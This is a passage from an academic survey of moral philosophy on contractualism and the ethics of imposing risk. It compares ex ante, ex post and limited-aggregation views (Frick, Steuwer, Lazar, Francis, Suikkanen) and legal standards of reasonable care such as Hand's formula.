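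In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) report a laboratory experiment in which giving people equal chances conflicted with giving them equal results. Most commonly, subjects chose fair chances before the outcome was known and switched to fair results once it was known. To test whether this was inconsistent, the researchers looked at what subjects planned to do in each contingency and whether they wanted to commit themselves in advance. They concluded that the most common attitude was consistent over time, and that people were applying a simple rule of fairness to whatever situation they were in. So a person who follows Frick's test need not be weak-willed or confused. But the researchers call the rule "naive", and its popularity doesn't make it right.

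Alec Walen's *Risks and weak aggregation* (2020) proposes a criterion that depends less on timing and uses different models of risk for different kinds of case. Sometimes the people whose claims might later conflict with everyone else's have a duty to waive them for the others' sake. In those cases, everyone's claims agree when we act, so we should judge the act by people's prospects. Where there is no such duty and we know there will be a conflict, we should judge it by outcomes.

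This seems to give the right answer about the experiments before the draw. Hardly anyone thinks Dora would have a duty to give up her life so that others can walk, so we should judge the rule by its outcomes and reject it. But if Dora has no such duty, it is hard to see why an unlucky child would have a duty to waive her claim. One might say that the doctors kill Dora, whereas the vaccine only fails to save the child, but then the difference between the cases would depend largely on the distinction between killing and failing to save.

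### Refusing to learn who will be harmed

If learning the victims' names can block a policy that is good for everyone, officials have a motive not to learn them. Suppose the guards bring the 100 people to the laboratory under hoods, and the doctors never see the list. As far as the doctors know, each of the million citizens has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of the 100. On Frick's approach, each named citizen again has a complaint of only 0.001, so the experiments are permitted at the last step too.

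Even if refusing to look is a voluntary act that must itself pass the test, it unfortunately does pass. Each citizen has an expected utility of 9.999 if the hoods stay on, but 9.8 if they are lifted, because the doctors would then have to stop. So, judged by what the doctors know, keeping the hoods on is in every citizen's interest, for the same reason that adopting the rule was.

Dora knows that she is under a hood, so if her complaint depends on what she knows, hiding her face from the doctors does not weaken it. But the doctors could sedate her before the draw so that she never found out, and nobody thinks that would make the experiments easier to justify to her.

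A better defence is to hold people responsible for what they could easily have found out. Frick makes a similar point about genetic testing, where a simple and free test would oblige us to protect the carriers. Lifting a hood takes no effort, so the doctors must act as if they had looked. This resolves the hood case, but a duty to look can't come from the citizens' prospects, which are better if nobody looks, so Frick would have to add it separately. The duty would also apply to the two-dose vaccine: if the early blood test were cheap, officials would have to run it and then switch to the vaccine that paralyses.

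Steuwer has a simpler answer because he counts only objective chances. Once the lottery has picked Dora, she has a full complaint of 10 whether or not anybody knows her name. He would also ask whether the children's bodies have already responded to the first dose, whatever the date of the laboratory report. If they have, the children who will die already have full complaints, and we may not give the second dose, with or without a blood test.

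Neither answer covers a procedure with no later step. Suppose the government builds a sealed machine. When an official presses a button, the machine picks 100 people by a truly random process and carries out the fatal experiments on them before anyone can intervene. At the time of the button press, nobody has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, on Frick's measure or on Steuwer's. There is only one act to assess, and the strongest complaint against it is 0.001. So both views permit using the machine, although it does to its victims exactly what the doctors would have done to Dora.

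Frick could accept this, as he accepts other random threats, but most people who are horrified by the experiments will find the machine no better. They may object to a government claiming the power to seize people and kill them for research. Endörfer describes a distinction of Kumar's that allows for this objection, between complaints about what an activity will do to you and complaints about the significance of permitting a certain kind of conduct, whatever follows from it. Everybody living under the rule could make the second kind of complaint at full strength before the draw, since the government would claim this power over all of them, not only the 100. It is hard to say how strong that complaint is, because many people accept military conscription. But if it is strong enough to rule out the machine, it also rules out the original scheme at the first step, and we don't need the decomposition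 test to explain why the experiments are wrong.

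## Views that combine the two readings

Several philosophers have tried to combine parts of both views, since the ex ante view permits letting 800 New Yorkers die to save Ted and the ex post view prohibits all air travel. Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists can't simply repair their own view, because two things they want from it conflict.

One view that combines the two readings is what Steuwer calls Ex Post Discounting. It ranks people in each outcome from worst off to best off, then reduces each person's complaint by the chance that whoever is in that position escapes harm. The other is Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, which requires treating risks alike when their expected losses are equal.

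### Gas

In the comet cases, the government must choose between Bob Johnson losing his leg and putting forty million Californians at risk. In *Wheel*, exactly one of them is certain to die, while in *Guns* each faces a separate gun. Steuwer adds *Gas*, in which the government releases a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic. If it does, everyone in California dies, and otherwise nobody is hurt. The expected number of deaths is one in all three cases.

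If death scores 100, Ex Post Discounting produces these complaints.

| | Worst-off Californian | Second worst-off | Third worst-off | All forty million added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Guns | 63 | 26 | 8 | 100 |
| Gas | 0.0000025 | 0.0000025 | 0.0000025 | 100 |

An ex post contractualist protects the Californians in Wheel, because whoever the ball hits has a complaint of 100 and Bob's is only 20. By Equal Treatment, she must protect them in Gas as well. But nobody in Gas has a complaint above 0.0000025, because the Californians all share the same fate and so run the same tiny risk. In a pairwise comparison, Bob's complaint is eight million times as strong. She can satisfy both principles only by adding the forty million complaints together. But then she needs a reason not to add up the football viewers' complaints against Jones.

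A defender of the ex post view might say that a small risk of death differs in kind from a minor annoyance, so many risks of death can together outweigh the loss of a leg, while many annoyances can't together outweigh agony. One of Steuwer's three objections is that an ex ante contractualist could say the same about the Wheel case, so this reply gives no reason to prefer the ex post view.

It also fails to deliver equal treatment. Suppose missing part of the match is as bad for one viewer as a one-in-forty-million risk of death. We should surely spare a million viewers that loss rather than remove that risk from one person, so viewers' complaints can together outweigh a small risk of death. Enough viewers' complaints could then outweigh those of everyone in Gas, though they could never outweigh Jones's.

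The third objection adapts a case from Frances Kamm. Two people are dying and we can save only one. Saving one of them requires an ambulance, which creates a tiny risk of killing a passer-by. If tiny risks of death always count, we must save the other person for that reason alone, which seems wrong.

Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists should permit Gas and give up Equal Treatment. They would then sometimes let a statistical victim die in cases where they would have saved an identified one, the same thing they criticise ex ante contractualists for doing.

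Another of his cases raises a problem about group size. Groundwater pollution will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical, which has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of killing each resident. If the state decides for everyone, there is a 63% chance of at least one death, so the worst-off resident has a complaint of 63. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is about 1.1% and the complaint is 1.1. If losing a finger gives a complaint of 2, the county may release the chemical, and so may every other county of that size or smaller, but the state may not release it for all of them at once. Each resident faces the same odds either way, so it is hard to say whom the state would wrong.

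### Relevant claims

Perhaps contractualists should allow some adding. Limited aggregation does this, and Francis describes Alex Voorhoeve's version as the most popular. It has four steps:

1. Each person has a claim against being harmed, as strong as the harm is bad.
2. Two claims compete if we can't satisfy both.
3. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest single claim that competes with it.
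4. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims.

Under this rule, we compare people one at a time to decide whose claims count, then add only those claims. Suppose death scores 100, a lost leg 20 and a headache 0.1. If a lost leg is relevant to a death, six lost legs outweigh one death. Headaches are not relevant to a death, so no number of them can outweigh it. We would also save five swimmers rather than one, without needing a tie-breaker.

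Voorhoeve's test for relevance appeals to duties of rescue. Suppose Yolanda can either protect herself from some harm or save Xavier's life. She would have to accept a headache to save him, but not the loss of her legs. She therefore can't complain if a third party saves Xavier instead of preventing her headache, so her claim to be spared the headache is irrelevant.

The relevance rule has a problem when there are more than two groups. Suppose we can save one person's life, some people's legs or a larger number of people's fingers, and that losing a finger is relevant to losing a leg but not to losing a life. With all three options open, the fingers don't count, and we should save the legs if there are enough of them. But if somebody else rescues the dying person, the fingers become relevant and we may have to save them instead of the legs, although we were never going to save the life. Van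 Gils (2019) argues that no version of the rule works with more than two competing groups.

Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, avoids this result by changing the rule so that a group can also defeat a claim. The life outweighs each finger, and the legs together outweigh the life, so nobody has a claim to keep a finger whether or not the life is at stake. He admits that similar reversals remain in other cases, but defends them by arguing that our choices also express attitudes to the people we don't help, so it can matter who is present.

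### How Lazar brings in risk

The four steps apply only when we know who will suffer what. Lazar says an extension to risk should let many small risks of death add up against one person's even chance of death, but never let headaches outweigh a high risk of death. It should allow someone to take a painkiller that might make them drowsy and then drive, since the risk to others is tiny. It should also allow this as a general practice, even though enough such journeys will eventually kill somebody.

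The usual way to extend a theory to risk is to score each option in each possible outcome and take the average, weighted by probability. Lazar shows why this fails. Suppose Xavier has a 99% chance of dying without treatment, and there is a 10% chance that a billion other people will all get a headache. We can treat Xavier or the others, but not both. Treating Xavier when he is ill scores a million and curing a headache scores 1, but the headaches score nothing in any outcome where Xavier is dying. Treating Xavier has an expected score of 990,000. Treating the others scores only if Xavier is well and they are ill, which has a probability of 0.001, but a billion cured headaches make the expected score a million. On this method, we should therefore leave Xavier to a 99% risk of death to prevent headaches that will probably never occur.

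Applying the relevance rule to each person's prospects also fails, because it makes small risks of death irrelevant however many people run them. Applying it to outcomes does better, but it can permit each choice in a series while forbidding the series as a whole. Suppose that preventing a large number of headaches exposes one person to a one-in-100,000 risk of death. The rule permits us to prevent them. But if we decide now to do this 100,000 times, with a different person at risk each time, we should expect one death. Each headache sufferer would have to put up with the pain to prevent that death, so none of them has a claim, and we may not begin the series.

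Lazar's own solution starts from how much a person would be obliged to risk to save others. Suppose terrorists are about to attack a subway station and an airport lounge, and each attack would kill 100 people on average. More people pass through the station, so each of them runs a smaller risk. That difference seems to have little effect on how much risk you would be obliged to take to stop either attack. Your obligation depends on your own prospects and the expected harm to the others. But you would not be obliged to accept a 90% chance of death to prevent headaches, however many there were.

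On his first hybrid rule, we therefore measure a person's own stake by their prospects and the opposing stakes by the harms people might actually suffer. The person has a claim unless the relevant stakes on the other side outweigh theirs by enough. We then satisfy the greatest total of claims. If nobody has a claim, we do whatever is best overall.

This rule could solve the problem of Ted, but only if morality can demand a great deal. Each of the eight million New Yorkers would presumably have to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk to save Ted's life, so none of them has a claim. If Ted would have to give up his life to save 800 people, he has no claim either, and we should save the 800. Otherwise he has the only claim, and we should save him and let the 800 die. Lazar thinks people will disagree about how much anyone has to sacrifice, and he treats this rule as a first attempt to be improved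 on.

Contractualists may also hesitate to accept his approach because he rejects their starting point, that we must settle everything by comparing individuals one to one. He lets a group's combined losses remove an individual's claim, but he preserves the judgement that nobody should die so that others can avoid headaches.

### Walen's two models

Walen would use people's prospects in some cases and outcomes in others, depending on whether those who turn out to be unlucky would have had a duty to waive their claims for everyone else's sake. In Mass Vaccination, his view lets us give the risky vaccine if we accept that the unlucky children have such a duty. In Wheel, it seems to protect the Californians, because we know that Bob's interests will conflict with those of whoever the ball would hit.

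This would also help with Steuwer's circle of preferences, which arises because people accept ten expected deaths from a vaccine but not from a roulette wheel. Citing Walen, Steuwer considers whether this is because the vaccine is a good gamble for everyone beforehand and the wheel is not. He replies that we would still give the vaccine if a few unidentifiable people could not benefit from it. It would be a bad gamble for them, but that doesn't seem to make vaccination wrong. Most risks we allow benefit many people but not everyone, as Jeb's case illustrates.

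Walen calls his view weak aggregation, so he too allows some aggregation. His approach handles the clearest cases on each side well, but it has difficulty with the many cases in between, where some people gain from a practice and a few, like Jeb, only bear its risks. We can hardly say that the risk is good for Jeb and that he therefore has a duty to waive his claim.

### Francis's three lotteries

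Francis thinks ex post contractualists have a deeper problem that they can't fix by adjusting their view for particular cases. His argument uses three lotteries, each with 100 million numbered tickets. If your number comes up, you die. In each case we can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger.

- In *Fair Lottery*, 99 million people each hold one ticket.
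- In *Unfair Lottery*, Ted holds 99 million tickets and nobody else has any.
- In *Single-Person Fair Lottery*, Bill holds one ticket and nobody else has any.

In both Fair Lottery and Unfair Lottery, there is a 99% chance that somebody will die, so the ex post view treats them alike. We should clearly protect Ted, so on that view the broken fingers must be irrelevant in both cases. But the fingers are relevant in Bill's case, because we may let him run his one-in-100-million risk to spare 99 million people a broken finger. Similarly, we may drive somebody with a broken finger to hospital, even though car journeys in the United States cause roughly one fatal injury per ten million trips.

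Bill and every other entrant in Fair Lottery face the same risk they would face as the only entrant. If the broken fingers count against Bill when he is the only entrant but not when 99 million others hold tickets too, then whether a claim counts depends on how many people oppose it. This violates what Francis calls the *Individualist Restriction on Claims*, under which the strength and relevance of a person's claim can't depend on how many equally strong claims oppose it, or on whether we could satisfy other people's claims at the same time.

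Otsuka would answer that someone in Fair Lottery will very likely die, and that this person has a strong claim even though we can't say who it is. Francis asks who has the claim. Suppose Bill's number is the one that will come up. If this gives him a strong claim when he is the only entrant, we can't know what to do without knowing the result. If it gives him a strong claim only when others enter too, his claim depends on the number of entrants. The same goes for every other ticket holder, so nobody has the strong claim. Francis argues that it doesn't help to say the victim's identity is not yet settled, because it is already settled that each of the 99 million lacks a strong claim.

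An ex post contractualist could refuse to assign claims before the draw and say that each outcome has its own claims, including a full one for Bill in the outcome where he dies. If she then counts each outcome separately, she faces the same problem that Lazar's billion headaches raise. In the 1% of cases where nobody dies, 99 million fingers will break, and their combined weight is enough to decide the choice even when Ted holds all the tickets. She could instead reject the Individualist Restriction. Francis allows that this is consistent, but thinks it gives up the best explanation of why headaches shouldn't be added up to outweigh a death.

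### Reducing a claim's strength but not its relevance

Francis keeps the ex ante view that people's claims depend on their prospects, but changes how risk affects those claims. He points out that the relevance rule uses a claim's strength to decide three things: how much the claim adds to the total, whether a stronger claim can exclude it, and whether it can exclude weaker claims. On his theory, we discount the claim by the improbability of the harm when deciding the first and third, but use the full size of the possible harm when deciding whether a stronger claim can exclude it.

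In the case of the 800 New Yorkers, the lottery has eight million entrants, and each entrant's claim adds 0.01 to the total. Ted's claim of 100 can't exclude these claims, because each New Yorker could suffer a loss as great as his. The claims add up to 80,000, so we should save the New Yorkers. Francis developed the theory for a harder version, in which a hundred people face certain death and there is only a small chance that millions will die together.

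The view also gives better verdicts in several earlier cases. In the minefield, a hundred labourers with claims of 0.1 each outweigh your claim of 1 against pneumonia, so you have to go out. In Gas, Wheel and Guns, the Californians' claims total 100 against Bob's 20, so we protect the Californians each time. This treats the comet cases alike without appealing to a "worst-off Californian". The risky vaccine is still permissible, since it is in each child's interest and nobody has an overall claim against it. Flying is also still permissible, because Jeb's tiny claim can't exclude the claims of people who would lose a little by staying on the ground.

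The theory doesn't help the person behind the ordinary glass, since the odds still favour sacrificing that person for every hostage. It also reverses Frick's verdict about the trapped miner, because the 100 other workers each have a claim of 2, which adds up to 200, and the miner has a claim of 100. Francis gives identified victims no priority partly for simplicity, and says a more complicated version could give them some.

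He also has to accept that trivial harms can sometimes outweigh a death. Suppose we can either save one Californian, whom a lottery will pick at random, or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. No Californian has a strong enough claim to exclude the migraines, so if there are enough Texans, we should prevent the migraines. Joe Horton finds it bizarre to hold this while also insisting that no number of migraines could outweigh the death of an identified person.

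Francis replies that we do treat these cases differently. One estimate put deaths from air pollution in 2015 at about 3.3 million. In-flight entertainment systems account for between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, manufacturing them kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people think we should obviously stop making them. If making them instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, a ban would seem much more plausible. Our intuitions do differ between the two cases, but perhaps partly because passengers don't think about pollution when they use these systems.

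Steuwer's ambulance case also applies to Francis's theory, although it predates Francis's paper. On that theory, the passer-by's one-in-forty-million risk of death is relevant to a claim against certain death, so it breaks the tie between two dying people. Francis could accept this, since we have some reason not to endanger the passer-by. But Kamm thought it wrong to let a sore throat decide which of two people lives, and the passer-by's risk seems no weightier.

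The theory also needs a rule about how to describe people. In Francis's example, a virus will kill Superman and give everyone else in the city a harm just too small to be relevant to a certain death. We know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. If we describe people by their ordinary names, each of the two men has a 50% chance of death, so the other harms are relevant and we should cure everyone else. If we use the name "Superman", he is certain to die and we should save him. Francis proposes that when everybody has the same information, our descriptions must match each person's own view of the risks they face. This rules out "whoever will die", but it does not settle the Superman case, because Superman knows who he is and we don't.

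Francis's view is only partly non-aggregative. He compares individuals to decide which claims count, then adds up the claims that do. He notes that his Individualist Restriction is weaker than Scanlon's, and that even a utilitarian could accept it by treating every claim as always relevant. His own view is not utilitarian because a person who faces probable death can exclude trivial claims, though a person who faces a small chance of death cannot, however many others share the risk.

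### Harm suffered and risk endured

Suikkanen keeps more of the original contractualist approach. On his *risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism*, people object to a principle based on how their lives actually went, without discounting what happened to them by how unlikely it was. They can also object to the risks they had to live under. If somebody plays Russian roulette on you and the chamber is empty, you can still complain about the risk. If the gun fires, you have a complaint about your death and a weaker one about the risk. Contractualists may add these complaints together because both belong to the same person.

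Suikkanen gives no figures, but we can use the scale from Mass Vaccination to see what his view requires. Suppose a person's total complaint is the harm suffered plus five times the risk endured, where risk is the possible harm times its probability.

| | Harm suffered | Risk endured | Total complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child paralysed under Vaccine 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Luckless child under Vaccine 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.05 |
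| Doomed child under Vaccine 3 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

This gives Frick's ranking, with the risky vaccine first and the one that dooms known children last, even though we look at how people end up. But it does so only if risk counts for at least about four times as much as harm. Otherwise the luckless child would have the stronger complaint and we would have to paralyse everyone. It also counts each paralysed child's injury twice, once as a harm and once as a risk that was certain to materialise. It is not obvious why someone who knew she would lose the use of a leg should have a complaint about the risk as well as the loss.

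The same weighting rules out the forced medical experiments. Someone paralysed by the disease has a total complaint of 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3, while Dora, who dies in the laboratory, has one of about 10. Suikkanen adds that Dora can object to losing control over her own body. The view also protects the person behind the ordinary glass, whose complaint would be about 12, compared with about 3 for each of the hostages who would be disfigured. Francis's theory does not reach either result on its own.

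Risks are harder to justify when the benefits are small. In Fried's stadium example, suppose each visitor gains 0.001 from a year of matches, and a passer-by dies during construction. For a disappointed visitor to have a stronger complaint than the person who died, risk would have to count for about 10,000 times as much as harm. At that weight, a person paralysed by the disease would have a complaint of about 2,000 and Dora one of about 20, so only the objection to using her by force could block the experiments. Suikkanen defends aviation by arguing that a ban would also lead to deaths and expose people to more serious risks. That is plausible for aviation, but a city without a stadium is not obviously more dangerous than a city with one.

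He could give up the idea of a single weight. He argues that whatever the right verdicts are, we can make his view match them by adjusting how strongly people can object to risks. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means that we choose the weights to fit the verdicts. To apply the view to a new case, we would need some independent reason to think that risk matters four times as much as harm, or 10,000 times.

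Suikkanen also applies the view to the trapped miner. He agrees with Frick that we should rescue the miner when the money would otherwise protect 100 workers, but not when it would protect a million and save 20,000 lives. In the smaller case, the miner can object both to dying and to being abandoned by people who had assured him of help. Each worker who dies in a later accident can object only to dying and to a slightly greater risk. In the larger case, he thinks a policy of always rescuing would expose everyone to so much danger over a lifetime that the workers' complaints would become stronger.

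It is hard to see how the number of workers could make this difference. Each worker's risk falls from 3% to 1% whether there are 100 of them or a million, so each has the same complaint about this decision either way. Suikkanen has to rely on people facing many such decisions in a lifetime. He also says that doomed children have a stronger complaint than luckless ones because they lived under a more serious risk. By the same reasoning, the trapped miner, who is almost certain to die, has a far stronger complaint than any worker with a 3% chance of dying, and we would have to rescue him rather than save the 20,000.

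## Reasonable care without adding up harms

Airlines, builders and drivers usually choose how much effort to put into reducing a risk, rather than whether to impose it at all. Lawyers call the precaution that people owe one another *reasonable care*, or due care, and they call taking less than that negligence. On one influential view, people take reasonable care when they minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, no matter who bears which cost. If ex ante contractualism is a real alternative to this view, it should sometimes require a different level of care.

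### Judge Hand's formula

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges outside her. The crew of the tug *Carroll* were moving barges nearby when the whole group broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore the evening before. If her owner, the Conners Company, had been careless in leaving her unattended, it would have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

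In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, the American appeal judge Learned Hand (1947) wrote for the court that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

Hand put no figures into the formula and used the algebra only to make the idea clearer. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden includes the attendant's freedom as well as his wages. He held only that the company should have had someone on board during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

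Economists usually read the formula as an instruction to minimise total cost. Suppose a barge owner could lose $100,000 in an accident and has three options.

| Attendant on board | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | 5% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| By day | $1,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Day and night | $3,000 | 0.5% | $500 | $3,500 |

A daytime attendant costs $1,000 and removes $4,000 of expected loss, so he is worth hiring. Adding a night attendant costs another $2,000 but removes only another $500, so the owner should hire only the first. Each added step has to be judged separately, because having someone on board day and night costs $3,000 and removes $4,500 of expected loss, which would wrongly seem to justify both attendants if the only alternative considered were having nobody. In general, if a level of care *x* costs C(*x*)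 and leaves a probability p(*x*) of losing L, the owner should choose the *x* that minimizes C(*x*) + p(*x*)L.

This calculation doesn't depend on who pays for the care or who would suffer the loss. That hardly mattered for the *Anna C*, since the company would have paid for the attendant and also owned the barge that sank. More often, one person saves money by being careless and somebody else gets hurt.

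### The precautions contractualists ask for

Scanlon asked the builders of transmission towers to take reasonable precautions, but he gave no formula for how much protection is enough. Fried explains that Scanlon considered doing something *sure* to injure another person nearly conclusive evidence of a lack of due care, while someone who only creates a risk may have been careful enough. Fried replies that people can avoid uncertain harms too, by giving up the activity that might cause them. Whether a harm is certain or only possible, we still have to decide whether avoiding it is worth what we would give up. She adds that Scanlon has since partly withdrawn his argument.

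Scanlon also required the tower workers to consent to the risk. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James suggests that this may be why we can build the towers even though we must rescue Jones at once. The tower workers know that the risks come with the job, whereas Jones's accident may be one that nobody had reason to expect. But consent can't justify risks to people like Jeb, the Amish farmer, who never agreed to have aeroplanes fly over him.

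In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, James Lenman (2008) writes that contractualism seems well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly. But he finds it difficult to say what "directly" means, partly because it is hard to justify giving special moral weight to a person's intentions.

Fried illustrates Lenman's approach with two cases from Frances Kamm. In the first, a town may let its ambulances speed when this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. In the second, an ambulance is about to hit a particular pedestrian, and the five patients inside will die if the driver brakes. Kamm thinks the town may not arrange beforehand that the driver will be unable to brake. On Lenman's explanation, which resembles Frick's decomposition test, the policy must still be acceptable to the pedestrian when the ambulance is about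 to hit him. At that point he can object that the driver is not taking reasonable precautions against harming him.

Minimising total harm would mean driving on, so Lenman's standard of care differs from Hand's here. But the two differ only once a particular person is in danger. That difference does not help the driver decide how fast to go when the road ahead is empty, and most decisions about precautions are of that kind.

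Rahul Kumar comes closer to answering this question. As Endörfer reports, Kumar thinks people at risk from falling debris could accept a principle that permits commercial flights if it sets standards of due care and gives anyone who is hurt a claim to compensation. Endörfer finds these conditions puzzling because, on the ex ante view, flying would be permissible even if airlines could provide neither due care nor compensation.

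The political philosopher Yunmeng Cai (2022) explains why airlines must nevertheless be careful when they can. In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, Cai argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower risk would have achieved a similar benefit. Suppose extra inspections would halve the danger to Jeb and cost each passenger almost nothing. Jeb can't reasonably reject a principle that permits flying, but he can reject one that lets airlines skip the inspections. Like the economists' test, this test considers one precaution at a time, but it compares the reduction in Jeb's danger with the cost to one passenger instead of the total cost to all of them.

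### Three cases

To see how much this matters, suppose we value a life at $10 million, so that a one-in-a-million risk of death counts as a loss of $10. The $10 million figure describes how people treat small risks, not what anyone would accept for certain death. If each of a million people would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Suppose too that everyone is about equally well off, so that a dollar matters as much to one person as to another.

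- *Shared Cost*. A product exposes each of a million customers to a one-in-a-million risk of death. A safety device would remove the risk and add $5 to the price that each customer pays.
- *Sole Owner*. The product and the device are the same, but the owner of the firm must pay the whole $5 million himself.
- *One Neighbour*. An activity would give ten million people a benefit worth $1 each and expose one neighbour to a one-in-ten risk of death.

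| | Adding everyone's gains and losses | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Cost | $10 million of risk against $5 million: fit the device | $10 against $5: fit the device |
| Sole Owner | $10 million of risk against $5 million: fit the device | $10 against $5 million: no duty to fit it |
| One Neighbour | $1 million of risk against $10 million of benefit: go ahead | $1 million against $1: do not go ahead |

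The two tests agree about Shared Cost because every customer faces the same risk and the same cost. Suppose each of *n* people faces a probability *p* of losing V, and a precaution would cost each of them *c*. The total cost, *nc*, is less than the total expected loss, *npV*, exactly when *c* is less than *pV*, because the *n* cancels out. Each customer would make that same comparison for herself, so the number of customers makes no difference. If the device cost $15 per customer, both tests would let the firm leave it out, although one customer would die on average.

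In Sole Owner the *n* does not cancel, because one person pays *nc* while each customer still loses only *pV*. In One Neighbour the benefits are spread across ten million people, while one person bears the whole risk. Pairwise comparison therefore protects anyone who bears a large burden alone, whether that is the potential victim, as in One Neighbour, or the person who creates the danger, as in Sole Owner.

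### When one person pays for everyone's safety

The verdict about Sole Owner is hard to accept, because the device would save one life on average for half of what we have assumed a life is worth. The owner could refuse to buy it even if it cost only $11, since each customer has a complaint of just $10. If there were a billion customers, he could refuse to spend $11 to prevent a thousand expected deaths.

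Other kinds of contractualist can avoid this result. There is a 63% chance that at least one customer will die, so a contractualist who discounts only by the chance that *somebody* dies will find a complaint of about $6.3 million against leaving out the device, which outweighs the owner's $5 million. On Francis's theory, small risks of death are relevant and can be added up, which leads to the same conclusion as Hand's formula. But anyone who accepts that theory no longer relies on pairwise comparison.

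An ex ante contractualist could reply that the owner seldom has to bear the cost alone. He could usually raise the price by $5, which would turn the case into Shared Cost. If he refused, each customer could complain that a principle requiring him to spread the cost would burden nobody by more than $5. The strict verdict would then apply only when he can't pass the cost on, for example because a rival sells the same product without the device. A regulator could solve that problem by requiring every firm to fit the device.

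A problem remains when firms spread costs less widely. Suppose the $5 million falls on 100,000 shareholders, who lose $50 each. Each shareholder's complaint is still five times as strong as a customer's, so under strict comparison the firm would not have to install the device. One reply is that shareholders are also other firms' customers. Suppose that over a lifetime each person uses a thousand products with this kind of risk and holds shares in twenty of the firms that make them. A rule requiring the device would cost her 20 × $50 = $1,000 and reduce her risks by the equivalent of 1,000 × $10 = $10,000, so nearly everyone would want the rule for her own sake.

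However, someone who follows the decomposition test can't use this argument, because when the firm pays for the device, each shareholder loses $50 and each customer gains only $10. The test that protects people from forced medical experiments therefore also protects shareholders from paying for safety. Frick can appeal to general well-being instead, but then the standard of care would be based on general well-being rather than on anybody's complaint. A sole owner who must pay the whole $5 million can reject even the lifetime rule, since $10,000 of extra safety hardly makes up for his loss.

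### James on good aggregation

James argues for separating how officials make decisions from why people should accept that way of deciding. Officials may have to add up lives and money, but the principle that allows them to do so can still be justified to each person. He calls this "good aggregation" and thinks it is unavoidable and entirely appropriate in public life.

Suppose a road agency can afford to improve one of two junctions. Improving the first would prevent three deaths a year, and improving the second would prevent one. If everyone drives through both junctions equally often, improving the first reduces each driver's own risk by three times as much. Each driver can therefore want the agency to count deaths even if she doesn't care about the total. James makes the same point about allowing ambulances to break traffic rules. We can justify the exemption by saying that each of us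 may need an ambulance someday, without mentioning that it reduces the overall number of deaths.

Endörfer objects that the total does matter. If speeding ambulances killed more people than they saved, we would surely reconsider letting them speed, and we wouldn't let them run red lights to deliver cold medicine. James can agree about both cases, because ambulances that killed more people than they saved would also worsen a typical resident's prospects, and nobody gains much from getting cold medicine a few minutes sooner. The two explanations lead to different conclusions only when some people run the risk and others need the ambulances.

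James says that general benefit is not enough to justify aggregation. Nobody can have a reasonable complaint about the particular risks they face, either. He applies this to workplaces, where people can demand steady improvements in safety if those improvements are affordable, even after accepting an arrangement that exposes workers to danger. The road agency must meet the same condition. If the residents near the second junction never use the first, and their junction is far more dangerous to each of them, they can object to a rule that always sends the money elsewhere.

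He also answers the complaint that contractualism is too vague to guide officials, whereas cost-benefit analysis gives a definite answer. He replies that a definite answer is no better than a coin toss unless we can justify the procedure that produced it. Officials could also follow established practice, or make do with their moral intuitions.

This defence explains why a contractualist doesn't have to forbid cost-benefit analysis. But it works best where everyone shares the benefits and risks, which is where the two tests already agree. James offers a surprising idea for cases where they disagree. Scanlon allows impersonal values to strengthen a personal complaint, and James suggests that the low overall cost of a precaution might also strengthen one. By one estimate, strong measures against climate change would cost the equivalent of one year's economic growth in fifty, which might strengthen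 an individual's objection to doing less. If that is right, the customers in Sole Owner could argue that $5 million is a small sum for the safety of a million people. But it would be hard to allow this argument without also allowing the football viewers to appeal to their numbers.

### Keating on precaution beyond cost-justification

Most people will like the pairwise verdict about One Neighbour better, because ten million people would each gain about enough to buy a cheap snack while one person would face a one-in-ten chance of dying.

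The tests disagree here partly because of the price we put on the risk. People who would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk would generally want much more than $1 million to accept a one-in-ten risk, and many would refuse any sum. If the neighbour's price for accepting the risk is above $10 million, adding up the gains and losses also forbids the activity. Pairwise comparison forbids it even if that price is $1 million, or only $2.

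The two tests also disagree about precautions. Suppose we could move the neighbour to an equally good house for $2 million, shared among the ten million beneficiaries. Hand's formula does not require this, since the move would remove only $1 million of expected harm. Pairwise comparison does require it, because each beneficiary would lose 20 cents and the neighbour would otherwise face a risk worth $1 million. It would require the move even at $9 million, or 90 cents each. The activity would stop being worth doing only if the move cost $10 million.

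Gregory Keating, an American legal scholar, has argued that the law sometimes demands precautions of this kind. James cites several of his papers, including *Pressing Precaution beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* and *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, both from 2003. Under Hand's formula, reasonable care is what one sensible person would do if all the costs and benefits were hers. Keating treats it as a question of fair terms between people who want the freedom to act and people who want to be secure from harm. Money can make up for a dented car, but not for death or devastating injury. He therefore thinks a significant risk of such injuries calls for more precaution than would minimise total cost.

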